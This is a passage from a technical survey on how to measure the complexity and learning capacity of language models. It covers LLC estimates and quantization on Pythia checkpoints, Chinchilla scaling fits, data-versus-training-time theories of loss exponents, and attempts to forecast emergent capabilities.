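Later studies of structure replace the single number with a list of susceptibilities for each token, one per network component. These are sensitive to how the network predicts that token. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses them to map the development of a 3-million-parameter language model, and *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) identifies responses to hundreds of patterns in Pythia-14M. Neither result gives a count of determined parameters.

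### Compressibility of the Pythia models

In the largest study of the LLC across checkpoints, Urdshals and colleagues studied Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000, or about 4 billion to 189 billion tokens, and excluded later ones because the original training runs appeared to be unstable.

Their idea was that a network with more determined parameters should tolerate less compression. They tested this mainly with quantization, which stores each weight with fewer possible values:

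1. Choose a range from −m to m, and move any weight outside it to the nearest end.
2. Divide the range into evenly spaced levels, and round every weight to the nearest one.
3. Try different values of m, and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.
4. Find the smallest number of levels that raises the loss by no more than 0.5.

The LLC rose smoothly during training in the models with at least 160 million parameters, and the required number of levels generally rose with it. A straight line fitted the relation with an R² of at least 0.98 over a large range of checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues excluded the other checkpoints from the fits, so this R² doesn't describe the whole period they studied. Other loss tolerances gave similar curves.

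The high R² is also less surprising than it seems, because any two measures that rise smoothly during training, as these do, will be strongly correlated. Urdshals and colleagues report that the curves look much the same when they plot the number of levels against training steps instead of against the LLC. A more demanding test would compare networks that had trained for equally long but had different LLCs.

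The relation was weaker or absent in several other cases:

- The quantization method failed for Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M at step 90,000. The estimated LLC of the 14M model was also very large there, probably because of unstable training.
- A cruder method, which sets m to the largest weight, gave worse straight-line fits.
- Factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. The fraction of parameters a model had to keep mostly rose with the LLC, but it leveled off late in training for the 6.9B model.
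- Models with higher LLCs mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. With noise of the same size for every weight, the pattern was less clear, probably because the weights themselves changed in size.
- Removing attention heads at random gave curves too uneven to compare with the LLC.

### Why the bits don't add up

Urdshals and colleagues explain the link between quantization and the LLC with an approximate formula. The number of bits needed per weight is about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε), where λ is the LLC, d is the number of parameters and ε is the tolerated rise in loss. They derive this by comparing the volume of one cell of the rounding grid with the volume of the low-loss region, which doesn't guarantee that the cell fits inside the region.

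The measured LLCs are far too small for this formula to explain the results. With ε = 0.5, raising the LLC of Pythia-14M by 100 would add only about 0.000007 bits per weight. The smallest change the experiment could detect, from 16 to 18 levels, adds 0.17 bits, about 24,000 times as much.

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their LLC estimates, in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, are unrealistically low. The quantization results therefore support using the LLC to rank checkpoints of one model, but not to count its parameters.

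Their theorem about description length is more precise. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a network architecture, and the sender wants to transmit n examples. The sender first describes one of the distributions the network can represent, then uses it to encode the examples.

The theorem uses a finite list of distributions, spaced so that every distribution the network can represent is within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 1/n from one on the list. A listed distribution gets a shorter code if a larger volume of weights produces distributions close to it. Near the true distribution, this volume shrinks as n^(−λ), so encoding a listed distribution there takes about λ·log n nats. The whole message is longer than the best possible encoding by this amount, apart from a smaller log log n term and a constant.

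With λ = 500, going from 1 million to 100 million examples adds about 2,300 nats, or 3,300 bits, to the description. The description grows because the extra data justify specifying the same parameters more precisely, while the learning coefficient stays at 500. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the LLC rises between checkpoints, which requires the network to move to weights with a higher coefficient.

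The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can exactly represent the distribution they come from. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full-length chunk of text as one example, which makes the independence assumption more reasonable for training data, but not for the long texts a model generates.

### Other measurements from 2026

More recent studies of Pythia track other kinds of dimension, and these don't always rise. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) measured the participation ratio at 19 checkpoints of the 1.4B model. This is roughly the number of directions in which the network's internal activity varies within a document. The ratio fell sharply at first, recovered, and fell again late in training.

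*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) found that the internal representations of the 1.4B model expanded and then compressed, while those of the 6.9B model were still expanding late in training. Both models had seen the same text, so the amount of data alone does not determine when this kind of dimension stops growing. The paper takes the continued expansion as a sign that the larger model needed more training.

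Both studies measure a network's activity rather than how precisely data determine its weights, so they neither confirm nor contradict the rise in the LLC. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) measured the effective rank of the weights themselves. In Pythia-14M, the effective rank dropped sharply near the end of training, just as the loss rose. OLMo-14M, a similar-sized model with a different architecture, showed neither change under the same training conditions. When trained on fewer tokens with a smaller batch size, OLMo-14M had a much lower effective rank, but its loss still did not rise.

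### Tokens, training time and learning rate

A later checkpoint has been trained on more tokens and for more optimization steps, and the learning rate has often changed, which could also alter the weights and therefore the LLC.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that quantization does more damage to models trained on more tokens, and extrapolated this trend to 100 trillion tokens. But *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) argues that the learning rate explains most of the apparent effect of data. In the OLMo2 models, the damage grew gradually while the learning rate fell slowly, then rose abruptly when the rate fell steeply at the end of training.

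The learning rate also fell during most of Pythia's training. Lau and colleagues found that lower learning rates led to higher LLCs in image classifiers, so a falling rate could raise both the LLC and the damage from quantization. Some of the close relation between the two in Pythia might therefore come from the learning rate rather than the additional text.

Hoogland and colleagues trained their small language model at a constant learning rate, so its stages can't be a result of the learning rate schedule. The stages could still depend on the number of steps rather than the number of tokens. Training copies of the network with different batch sizes would help separate the two, since the copies would reach the same number of tokens after different numbers of steps. Starting two runs from the same checkpoint and lowering the learning rate in only one would isolate the effect of the schedule.

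### Fixed resolution

These studies also keep nβ, which controls the resolution of the LLC estimate, constant across checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 throughout, although the number of training sequences grew from about 2 million to 92 million. Under the theoretical setting, β = 1/log n, nβ would have risen from about 140,000 to 5 million. Because nβ was fixed, the measured rise in the LLC reflects changes in the weights, not the finer resolution that more data would provide.

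Training and a larger nβ can raise the LLC by the same amount. With nβ = 30 and a localization strength of 300, a direction with curvature 1 adds 0.045 to the LLC. If training raises the curvature to 10, the direction adds 0.25. Raising nβ to 300 without changing the weights also gives 0.25. Even at fixed nβ, the LLC can rise because existing directions have become more sharply curved, not because the network has begun to use new ones.

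Measuring each checkpoint at several values of nβ would help separate these possibilities. Hoogland and colleagues varied β along with the other sampler settings, but only to find settings that gave stable estimates, and they show the results for the final checkpoint of a regression transformer. *Interpreting Complexity*, a forum post, reports interpretable structure at more than one of the sampling temperatures tried on a small transformer that had learned modular addition and multiplication. It doesn't trace how the LLC changes with β as a language model trains.

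Another forum post, *memorization generalization in practice*, proposes using such a sweep to study individual circuits. The least efficient circuits should be the first to disappear into the noise as the temperature rises, so the loss at each temperature would indicate how efficient the remaining circuits are.

The main obstacle is the sampler. Hoogland and colleagues explain that a larger nβ requires smaller steps, which require larger batches and longer runs. Settings that work at the end of training can also fail at earlier checkpoints. Even at nβ = 30, one estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on a high-end GPU, so ten values of nβ at ten checkpoints would take at least 350 hours.

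## Learning curves as evidence of finer structure

Developers of large language models have already measured learning curves, which plot test loss against the amount of data, so calculating the learning capacity of these models requires no new training.

These curves usually follow a power law. The reducible loss, meaning the part that more data can remove, is about A·n^(−α), where A is a constant and α is the loss exponent. Its slope is −α·A·n^(−α−1). Multiplying the size of this slope by n² gives the learning capacity:

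C = α·A·n^(1−α)

If α is 1, the capacity stays constant at A, as in the flat regions that Chen and colleagues report for some image classifiers. If α is less than 1, the capacity keeps growing as data increases. With α = 0.3, each tenfold increase in data multiplies the capacity by 5.

### The capacity implied by the Chinchilla curve

The best-known curve for language models comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens and used the results to design Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. Their formula for the loss is a constant plus two terms, one that shrinks with the number of parameters and one that shrinks with the number of tokens, D.

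Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the fit. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the published data exponent of 0.28 was a rounded version of 0.2849. They recovered 245 results from the colors of the points in a published figure, set aside five outliers, and fitted the formula again. The data term changed from 410.7/D^0.2849 to 2,085/D^0.3658. The two versions imply these capacities:

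| Tokens | Data term, original fit | Capacity, original fit | Data term, refit | Capacity, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.58 | 1.7 billion | 0.46 | 1.7 billion |
| 100 billion | 0.30 | 8.6 billion | 0.20 | 7.2 billion |
| 1.4 trillion | 0.14 | 57 billion | 0.075 | 38.5 billion |

Both fits give Chinchilla a capacity of some tens of billions. The rounded exponent would have given 64 billion.

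The fits differ partly because they give different estimates of the irreducible loss, which no amount of data can remove. The estimate is 1.69 in the original and 1.82 in the refit, and the higher value leaves less loss for data to remove. Nobody can observe the irreducible loss directly, so any capacity calculated this way is uncertain too. The bottom row is also an extrapolation, since the models behind the fits were trained on at most about 500 billion tokens.

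### Why this is not a count of Chinchilla's parameters

Doubling the capacity gives an effective dimension of 113 billion for the original fit and 77 billion for the refit, both larger than Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters. This can happen because the formula's data term doesn't depend on model size, so it describes a model with unlimited parameters.

The mismatch is much worse for small models. For a model with 70 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens, both fits imply an effective dimension of about 2 billion, or roughly 30 per parameter. Morris and colleagues' experiments on memorizing random data suggested only about 5 degrees of freedom per parameter.

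The capacity of a finite model should eventually level off, and there is some evidence that it does. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that models trained on far more data than usual keep improving, but more slowly than the fitted formulas predict.

The theory behind the learning capacity also assumes that examples are independent, but neighboring tokens are dependent. Each document can instead be counted as one example, like the chunks of text that Urdshals and colleagues suggest. This leaves the capacity unchanged as long as the loss is also totaled over the document. With documents of 1,000 tokens, n² becomes a million times smaller, but the slope it multiplies becomes a million times larger, because each example has 1,000 times the loss and each added example brings 1,000 times the text. Duplicated or closely related documents would still violate the independence assumption.

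A more serious problem is that gradient descent, unlike Bayesian learning, leaves some loss that further training steps would remove. When a model sees each token only once, more data also means more steps, so the capacity formula counts the benefit of longer training as a benefit of more data.

### Usable context grows with data

A loss curve shows how much a network's loss fell with more data, but not what the network learned. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) connect the loss exponent to one thing the network learns, which is to use words from further back in the text.

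Suppose we count how often each token appears k places after each other token, then subtract the frequency expected by chance. The result is a table of correlations at distance k, and its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation. In text, this strength falls roughly as k^(−b), where b is the correlation exponent. Counting over D tokens gives each entry an error of about 1/√D, for the same reason that the error bar on an average is σ/√n. A correlation at distance k is therefore detectable only if k^(−b) is larger than about 1/√D, which requires

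D > k^(2b), up to a constant factor.

This is a threshold data size for each context length. Conversely, the usable context with D tokens grows as D^(1/(2b)).

Comparing the free energies of a simple and a complex solution gives nearly the same threshold. Using a weak correlation of strength s lowers the loss by an amount proportional to s², so using the correlation at distance k improves the dataset's total log-likelihood by about D·k^(−2b). This gain becomes noticeable when D reaches about k^(2b), up to a logarithmic factor.

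Cagnetta and colleagues derive the loss from the usable context, using the fact that a longer context makes the next token more predictable. Given the previous k tokens, the average uncertainty about the next one falls toward its limit as k^(−g), where g is the entropy exponent. Substituting the usable context for k gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−g/(2b)).

They tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

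| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent, g | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent, b | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted loss exponent, g/(2b) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured loss exponent (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The measured exponents come from the eight smallest datasets in each case. Including four larger TinyStories datasets lowers the measured range to 0.149–0.175. The theory predicts some slowing at these larger sizes, because the usable context starts to approach the networks' maximum context length.

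Cagnetta and colleagues trained new GPT-2-style transformers for each dataset size, most with about 98 million parameters, and repeated the TinyStories test with Llama-style ones. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes through the data for each dataset size, and checked whether larger networks did better. The amount of data, rather than network size, should therefore have limited the loss.

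The prediction has no adjustable constants, but it depends partly on trained networks. Long contexts are too varied to count directly, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated g from the losses of the networks trained on the most data. Two very different language models, Mamba, which is not a transformer, and infini-gram, which looks up matching passages, gave consistent values. For WikiText, only the first three context lengths had settled enough to use, so the researchers estimated g from three points.

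A more demanding test separates the loss by context length. Each context length k has its own learning curve, and the curves for longer contexts bend downward at larger dataset sizes. When Cagnetta and colleagues multiplied each loss by k^g and divided each dataset size by k^(2b), the curves collapsed onto a single curve. This collapse requires g and b each to be about right, whereas the predicted loss exponent depends only on their ratio.

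The one exception was the Llama-style networks on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with b between 0.6 and 0.7. With b = 0.65, the predicted loss exponent would be 0.25, but their overall loss was still compatible with an exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use any context within its reach. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than the overall curve, which supports the assumption. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to learn slowly within the usable context, which would make the loss exponent smaller.

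With the TinyStories value of b, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data, and extending it tenfold takes about 58 times as much. For WikiText, a tenfold extension could take 36 to 158 times as much data, because b is uncertain. Converting these ratios into token counts requires locating one threshold first.

This kind of forecast is attractive because measuring correlations in a large text collection takes much less computation than training a network on it. But extrapolating b is risky. In WikiText, the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the largest datasets in the experiments made only a few tens of tokens usable. The threshold may also depend on the architecture. In an artificial hierarchical language, convolutional networks learned more from the same data than the theory allows.

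The measurements also suggest that language may belong to the power-law class described by Bialek and colleagues. If the uncertainty falls as k^(−g), the predictive information in a stretch of N tokens grows as N^(1−g), which is about N^0.68 for TinyStories and N^0.74 for WikiText. This supports their earlier hints that new regularities keep appearing in text, although only over short contexts.

### How abrupt gains add up to a smooth curve

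A smooth loss curve could also be the sum of many abrupt improvements. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills and facts, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. In their model, the k-th most common skill is useful on a share of examples proportional to k^(−(z+1)), where z is a positive constant. A network learns a skill once its training set contains a minimum number, m, of examples that use it.

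The threshold data size for a skill is therefore m divided by the share of examples that use it. With z = 0.5 and m = 100, the thresholds are:

| Skill | Share of examples | Threshold data size |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 38% | 260 |
| 10th | 1.2% | 8,300 |
| 100th | 0.038% | 260,000 |
| 1,000th | 0.0012% | 8.3 million |

The reducible loss is the sum of the losses from all the skills not yet learned, and it falls as D^(−z/(z+1)), or D^(−1/3) in this example. If each skill lowers the loss by 1 nat whenever it is useful, learning the 1,000th lowers the average loss by only about 0.00001 nats, a step too small to notice in the overall curve. According to *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), Hutter had earlier derived a similar power law from discrete features with power-law frequencies.

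In this model, the learning capacity is proportional to the number of skills learned. If a network has learned K skills and each saves G nats when it is useful, the capacity is m·G·K/(z+1). Each skill in the example adds about 67 to the capacity, whereas a well-determined parameter in an ordinary model adds ½. The loss curve doesn't determine m or G, so it can't be used to work out how many skills a given capacity represents.

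The learning curve also cannot show whether learning is discrete. A linear model with fixed curvatures proportional to i^(−(z+1)) learns every direction gradually, yet it has the same loss exponent if its true weights are drawn at random from the prior.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the discrete version on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input contained a code for one subtask and 100 random bits, and the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with z = 0.4. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

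The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these tokens draws on several skills. They may be right, but then discrete skills could produce gradual curves as well as sharp drops, which makes the hypothesis difficult to refute.

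The model predicts that if every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss should fall as a power law in model size, with exponent z, and in data, with exponent z/(z+1). The Chinchilla refit has a model-size exponent of 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted data exponent is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. Its alternative, the Domino model, assumes the network learns skills one after another and predicts equal exponents for model size and training steps. That prediction is closer to the published values, although the paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes them.

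### Learning statistical modes

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, July 2026) gives a third account, which replaces discrete skills with statistical patterns called modes. It starts from a table of how much each output token reveals about each other one, given the input and the rest of the output. The modes are the eigenvectors of this table after it is averaged over all the training tasks.

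The strength of the k-th mode falls as k^(−ν), and its share of what the network must predict falls as k^(−μ). If D tokens are enough to learn the modes stronger than about 1/D, the data needed to learn mode k is proportional to k^ν. The number of learned modes therefore grows as D^(1/ν), and the loss exponent is (μ − 1)/ν.

When μ equals ν, the loss exponent is 1 − 1/ν, the same as for a linear model with fixed curvatures and true weights drawn from the prior. Under this law, the two Chinchilla fits would require curvatures that fall with an exponent of about 1.4 or 1.6, but the exponents measured from Hessian spectra are close to 1, which would leave the loss almost flat. A separate exponent for the prediction target could help explain the difference, although Majumdar's modes come from a different matrix.

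Majumdar did not measure μ or ν in training text, and the value of ν inferred from Chinchilla is hard to believe. The theory predicts that the ratio of the model-size exponent to the data exponent is ν/(d(ν + 1)), where d describes the architecture. The refit gives a ratio of 0.95, which Majumdar considers consistent with d near 1 and a moderately large ν. If d were exactly 1, ν would be about 19. The second mode would then be 600,000 times weaker than the first, and 1.4 trillion tokens would reveal only about four modes, ignoring constant factors. Given the uncertainty in the exponents, ν could be as low as 7, but that would still give only about 50 modes.

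The table also has only one row per output token, so the number of modes cannot exceed the length of the output. So few modes seem unlikely to account for a capacity in the tens of billions.

In Majumdar's formula, unlike Chinchilla's, only the scarcer resource, data or parameters, limits the loss. The learning capacity of a fixed-size model would therefore rise with data, then drop to zero once parameters became the limit. With the refitted terms, a 70-billion-parameter model would reach that point at about 1.1 trillion tokens. The slow but continued improvement reported in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* suggests a more gradual change.

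### Data or training time

In all these theories, the loss exponent depends on the structure of the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time, whatever the details of the data. On this view, loss appears to depend on the amount of data only because models trained on more tokens usually train for longer.

The argument rests on a mechanism from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. To predict one token with near certainty, the model needs scores that are far apart. Let s be their typical spread. While s is large but still well below its final value:

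1. The reducible loss is proportional to 1/s, so its gradient is proportional to 1/s².
2. Training follows the gradient, so s grows at a rate proportional to 1/s².
3. This makes s grow as the cube root of training time, t.
4. The loss therefore falls as t^(−1/3).

Liu and colleagues confirmed this exponent in a one-layer network trained to match a fixed set of weights. It also appeared when they added layers, gave the data a power-law structure, or trained a small classifier on handwritten digits.

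Liu and Gore then examined Pythia checkpoints, measuring time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. They report fitted exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 for four models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. After they subtracted the level at which each model's loss would settle, the curves for different sizes nearly coincided.

The mechanism explains only part of this behavior. In Pythia, the spread of the scores stopped growing partway through training, but the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights rather than their size. Their solvable theory doesn't cover these changes in direction.

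If training time does control the loss, a learning curve can greatly overstate the effective dimension. The one-layer network has 4,096 weights, and the capacity of an ordinary Bayesian model of that size could not exceed 2,048. Each training step used 1,024 new examples. If the loss were 0.1 after 1,000 steps and falling as t^(−1/3), the capacity formula would give about 34,000, nearly all of it due to slow training.

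The same effect could explain why the Chinchilla formula implies 30 determined dimensions per parameter for a small model, and why small Pythia models follow the same curve as large ones instead of running out of parameters sooner.

The Chinchilla results cannot settle the question. The two data exponents estimated from them, 0.28 and 0.37, fall on either side of 1/3. Also, every Chinchilla run made a single pass through its data, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, so the amounts of data and training rose together.

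Cagnetta and colleagues provide better evidence that the amount of data matters separately from the number of training steps. They tried between 8 and 64 passes through each dataset and kept the settings with the lowest loss, so too few training steps should not have been the main limit. The loss still depended on the amount of text, and the measured exponents differed between TinyStories and WikiText. However, they tuned the settings less thoroughly for the largest datasets.

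Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right at different stages. Early in training, a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become sharply peaked and the exponent approaches 1/3.

Some of the disagreement may also come from how the researchers fitted their curves. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes, whereas the Chinchilla and Pythia fits first subtract a constant, which makes the curve steeper. For a model of unlimited size, the Chinchilla refit gives a total loss of 1.82 + 2,085/D^0.3658. The slope of this total on logarithmic axes is 0.18 at 250 million tokens and 0.14 at 1 billion, almost the same as the exponents measured on TinyStories and WikiText. A fair comparison of the theories would require fitting both sets of curves the same way.

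### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the amount of unique text while keeping training time fixed. They might train one network for one pass over 16 billion tokens and an identical network for 16 passes over 1 billion. Both would take the same number of steps with the same learning rates.

If only training time matters, the two networks should reach the same loss. If the data term in the Chinchilla refit depends only on unique text, it should be 0.39 for the first network and 1.06 for the second. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would give separate exponents for data and time. The researchers would also need to tune the weight decay, since a network that sees the same text 16 times can overfit.

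Liu and Gore expect reused data to work well only once a dataset is large and varied enough, so a gap at 1 billion tokens would refute them only if it persisted with much larger datasets. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) takes the opposite position. Its version of the quantization model assumes that further passes over the same text add no new rare skills, so the amount of unique text limits how many of these skills a network can learn.

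Existing results cover only part of what is needed for this experiment. *Practical Scaling Laws* uses five published sets of runs to fit a formula with separate terms for unique tokens and training tokens, but each set includes only some combinations of model size, unique data and training length.

Measuring the loss at each context length would sharpen the test. With the WikiText value of b, the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues predicts that the network trained on 16 billion unique tokens can use a context about four times as long as the network trained on 1 billion. If training time determines the usable context length instead, it should be the same for both networks.

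## Tests of whether new capabilities can be forecast

Forecasting a particular capability takes more than extending the overall loss curve, because one new structure may change the average loss too little to notice. In the small-model experiments, a more complex solution gains more posterior weight than a simple one once n·ΔL > Δλ·log n + c. A forecast based on this formula needs four things:

| Quantity | Can researchers measure it before the structure forms? |
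|---|---|
| Loss gain, ΔL | Sometimes, if they know which regularity the structure would capture and can count it in the text |
| Added complexity, Δλ | Not in the network itself, only by mathematics or from another network that already has the structure |
| Constant terms, c | Rarely, since they depend on the prior and on the shape of a region the network has not reached |
| Link from structure to task score | Only from other models that have learned the task |

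Cagnetta and colleagues come closest to measuring in advance how much a new capability would lower the loss, because the correlations that set their data thresholds can be observed in the training text. Their method works for correlations between words a fixed distance apart, but no comparable method exists for counting how much text would become easier to predict if a model could plan or find software bugs.

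Δλ is the difference between two learning coefficients. An LLC estimate at the current weights gives only one of them, because the other belongs to a solution that training hasn't reached yet.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were absent in smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues traced many of these jumps to the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, steady gains in per-token accuracy produce a sharp rise in the score, from 11% when the model gets 80% of tokens right to 35% at 90% and 60% at 95%.

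This explanation doesn't cover every case. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) plotted the probability of the correct answer, which changes continuously, for two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (a set of exam-style questions) and CommonsenseQA, and still found a sudden improvement on both.

The choice of metric can also change when a capability seems to appear within a single training run. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. The log-probability of the right answer passed its halfway point 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%, when accuracy was typically still between 0 and 15%. A continuous score can therefore give early warning of a capability, but only to someone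 who is already testing for it.

The average loss provides much less advance warning of new capabilities. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) decomposes the loss and finds sudden improvements that are not visible in the smooth average.

### The order in which skills appear

Models may acquire capabilities in a predictable order, even if the timing is hard to predict. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested public checkpoints from four model families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 tasks. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as forming a plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple operations, such as translating a word and then capitalizing it.

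A task counted as acquired when a model's accuracy on it first reached 80%. The rank correlation between pairs of models in their order of acquisition averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early in every model, followed by changes of case, then plurals and verb forms, then translation.

Liu and colleagues describe nine models, but their table of correlations has ten, including a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model missing from their list. They report 45 pairs of models, which is correct for ten models, but their appendix gives 36, which is correct for nine. The discrepancy matters little, because leaving out the extra model changes the average correlation only from 0.81 to 0.82.

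The definition of acquisition matters much more. When Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a fraction of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and the lowest was 0.08. Under this definition, a weak model whose best score on a task is 10% reaches half its best at 5%, when it still can't do the task usefully. The fixed threshold is a reasonable choice, but the stable order depends on it.

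Tasks that a model never learned also tied for last place in its ranking, so some of the agreement reflects which tasks are too hard, not the order in which models learn the rest.

A task's components don't fully determine its place in the order in which tasks appear. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than either component. It appeared before one component in 19 cases and before both in the other 3. Those 3 all involved picking out a first letter.

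An order like this supports a limited forecast. If earlier models learned translation soon after plurals, a new model that has just learned plurals will probably learn translation before long. We can't tell from the order how many tokens that will take, and it includes only tasks that researchers have already tested on other models.

### Predicting a skill from similar skills

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change during training, without using that task's own scores. They estimated it from the accuracies of other tasks, giving the most weight to tasks that produced similar internal activity in the network just before it answered. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model.

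The method predicts accuracy across tasks but can't forecast future accuracy, because estimating one task's accuracy after 500 billion tokens requires the other tasks' accuracies at that same point. It also builds each task's representation only from prompts the model answered correctly, so it can't handle a capability the model lacks entirely.

R² is a squared correlation, so it can be high even when a predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong level. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to predict composite ones in the 13-billion-parameter model, R² rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error rose from 10 to 24 percentage points. They had also dropped tasks whose accuracy barely changed during training, which left 26 composite tasks.

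### Chance differences between training runs

Most studies train only one model of each size, so they can't show how much the results depend on the random seed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. One test was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different points in training.

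The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between neighboring checkpoints, which were about 2 billion tokens (1,000 steps) apart for most of training. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier network was almost able to do the task, although its outputs barely showed it.

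In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of random seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, separating networks that had learned a general method from those that had not. As the networks grew, the share in the successful cluster increased gradually, but the most common score jumped. Training one network per size could therefore show either a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seeds. The metric did not create the two clusters, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy.

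They found the same pattern in a language model as they varied the amount of relevant data. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, then trained 80 copies on news articles mixed with MMLU questions:

| Share of MMLU questions | Result across 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored near zero |
| 10% | Some scored near zero, others 25% or more |
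| Above 20% | All scored around 25% or more |

Random guessing scores 25%, so most of this change came from learning to give a valid multiple-choice answer rather than from new knowledge. Still, going from rare to reliable success took roughly four times as much relevant data. In the earlier threshold example, the complex solution's share of the posterior rose from 10% to 90% with only 13% more data. If real training usually varies this much, a forecast should give the probability of acquiring a capability at each amount of data instead of a single threshold.

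### Early warnings from complexity and curvature

No published study appears to have used an LLC or Hessian measurement to correctly predict when a language model would acquire a capability. The closest attempts used much smaller networks, and in most of them researchers looked for signals only after training had finished.

Billa made the most direct comparison, in the 405,000-parameter transformer, and found that the LLC gave no distinct signal before the network learned a task. Billa writes that the LLC peaked near step 400 and then fell continuously, but in a figure caption describes it as rising together with accuracy on modular arithmetic. Neither pattern would give advance warning. The test may have been insensitive, however, because it used a localization strength of 10,000, compared with 300 in the Pythia measurements, and strong localization hides weakly curved directions unless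 nβ is also large.

The largest Hessian eigenvalue did better. In all eight hard cases, it changed before the network learned the task. But it was very noisy. For modular arithmetic, it swung between 200 and 1,600 during the first 2,000 steps.

Billa's preferred signal was the effective rank of the network's internal activity on each task. It fell sharply and then recovered before the network learned any of the hard tasks. But the fall came within about the first 1,000 steps for every task, so it would precede anything the network learned later. It also did not predict which of the hard tasks the network would learn first.

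In Pythia, the rank at step 1,000 also did not show which of two models would later learn to solve a set of logic puzzles. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the rank had fallen and recovered by that step, roughly 49,000 steps before the model began to solve the puzzles. The rank fell and recovered in the same way in the 410-million-parameter model, but that model's accuracy on the puzzles peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%.

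Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, found a more promising signal in small networks that memorize their training data before they generalize. The commutator defect measures whether the order of training steps matters:

1. Take one step on batch A and then one on batch B.
2. Return to the starting weights and take the steps in the opposite order.
3. Measure the distance between the two final settings of the weights, and divide by the sizes of the steps.

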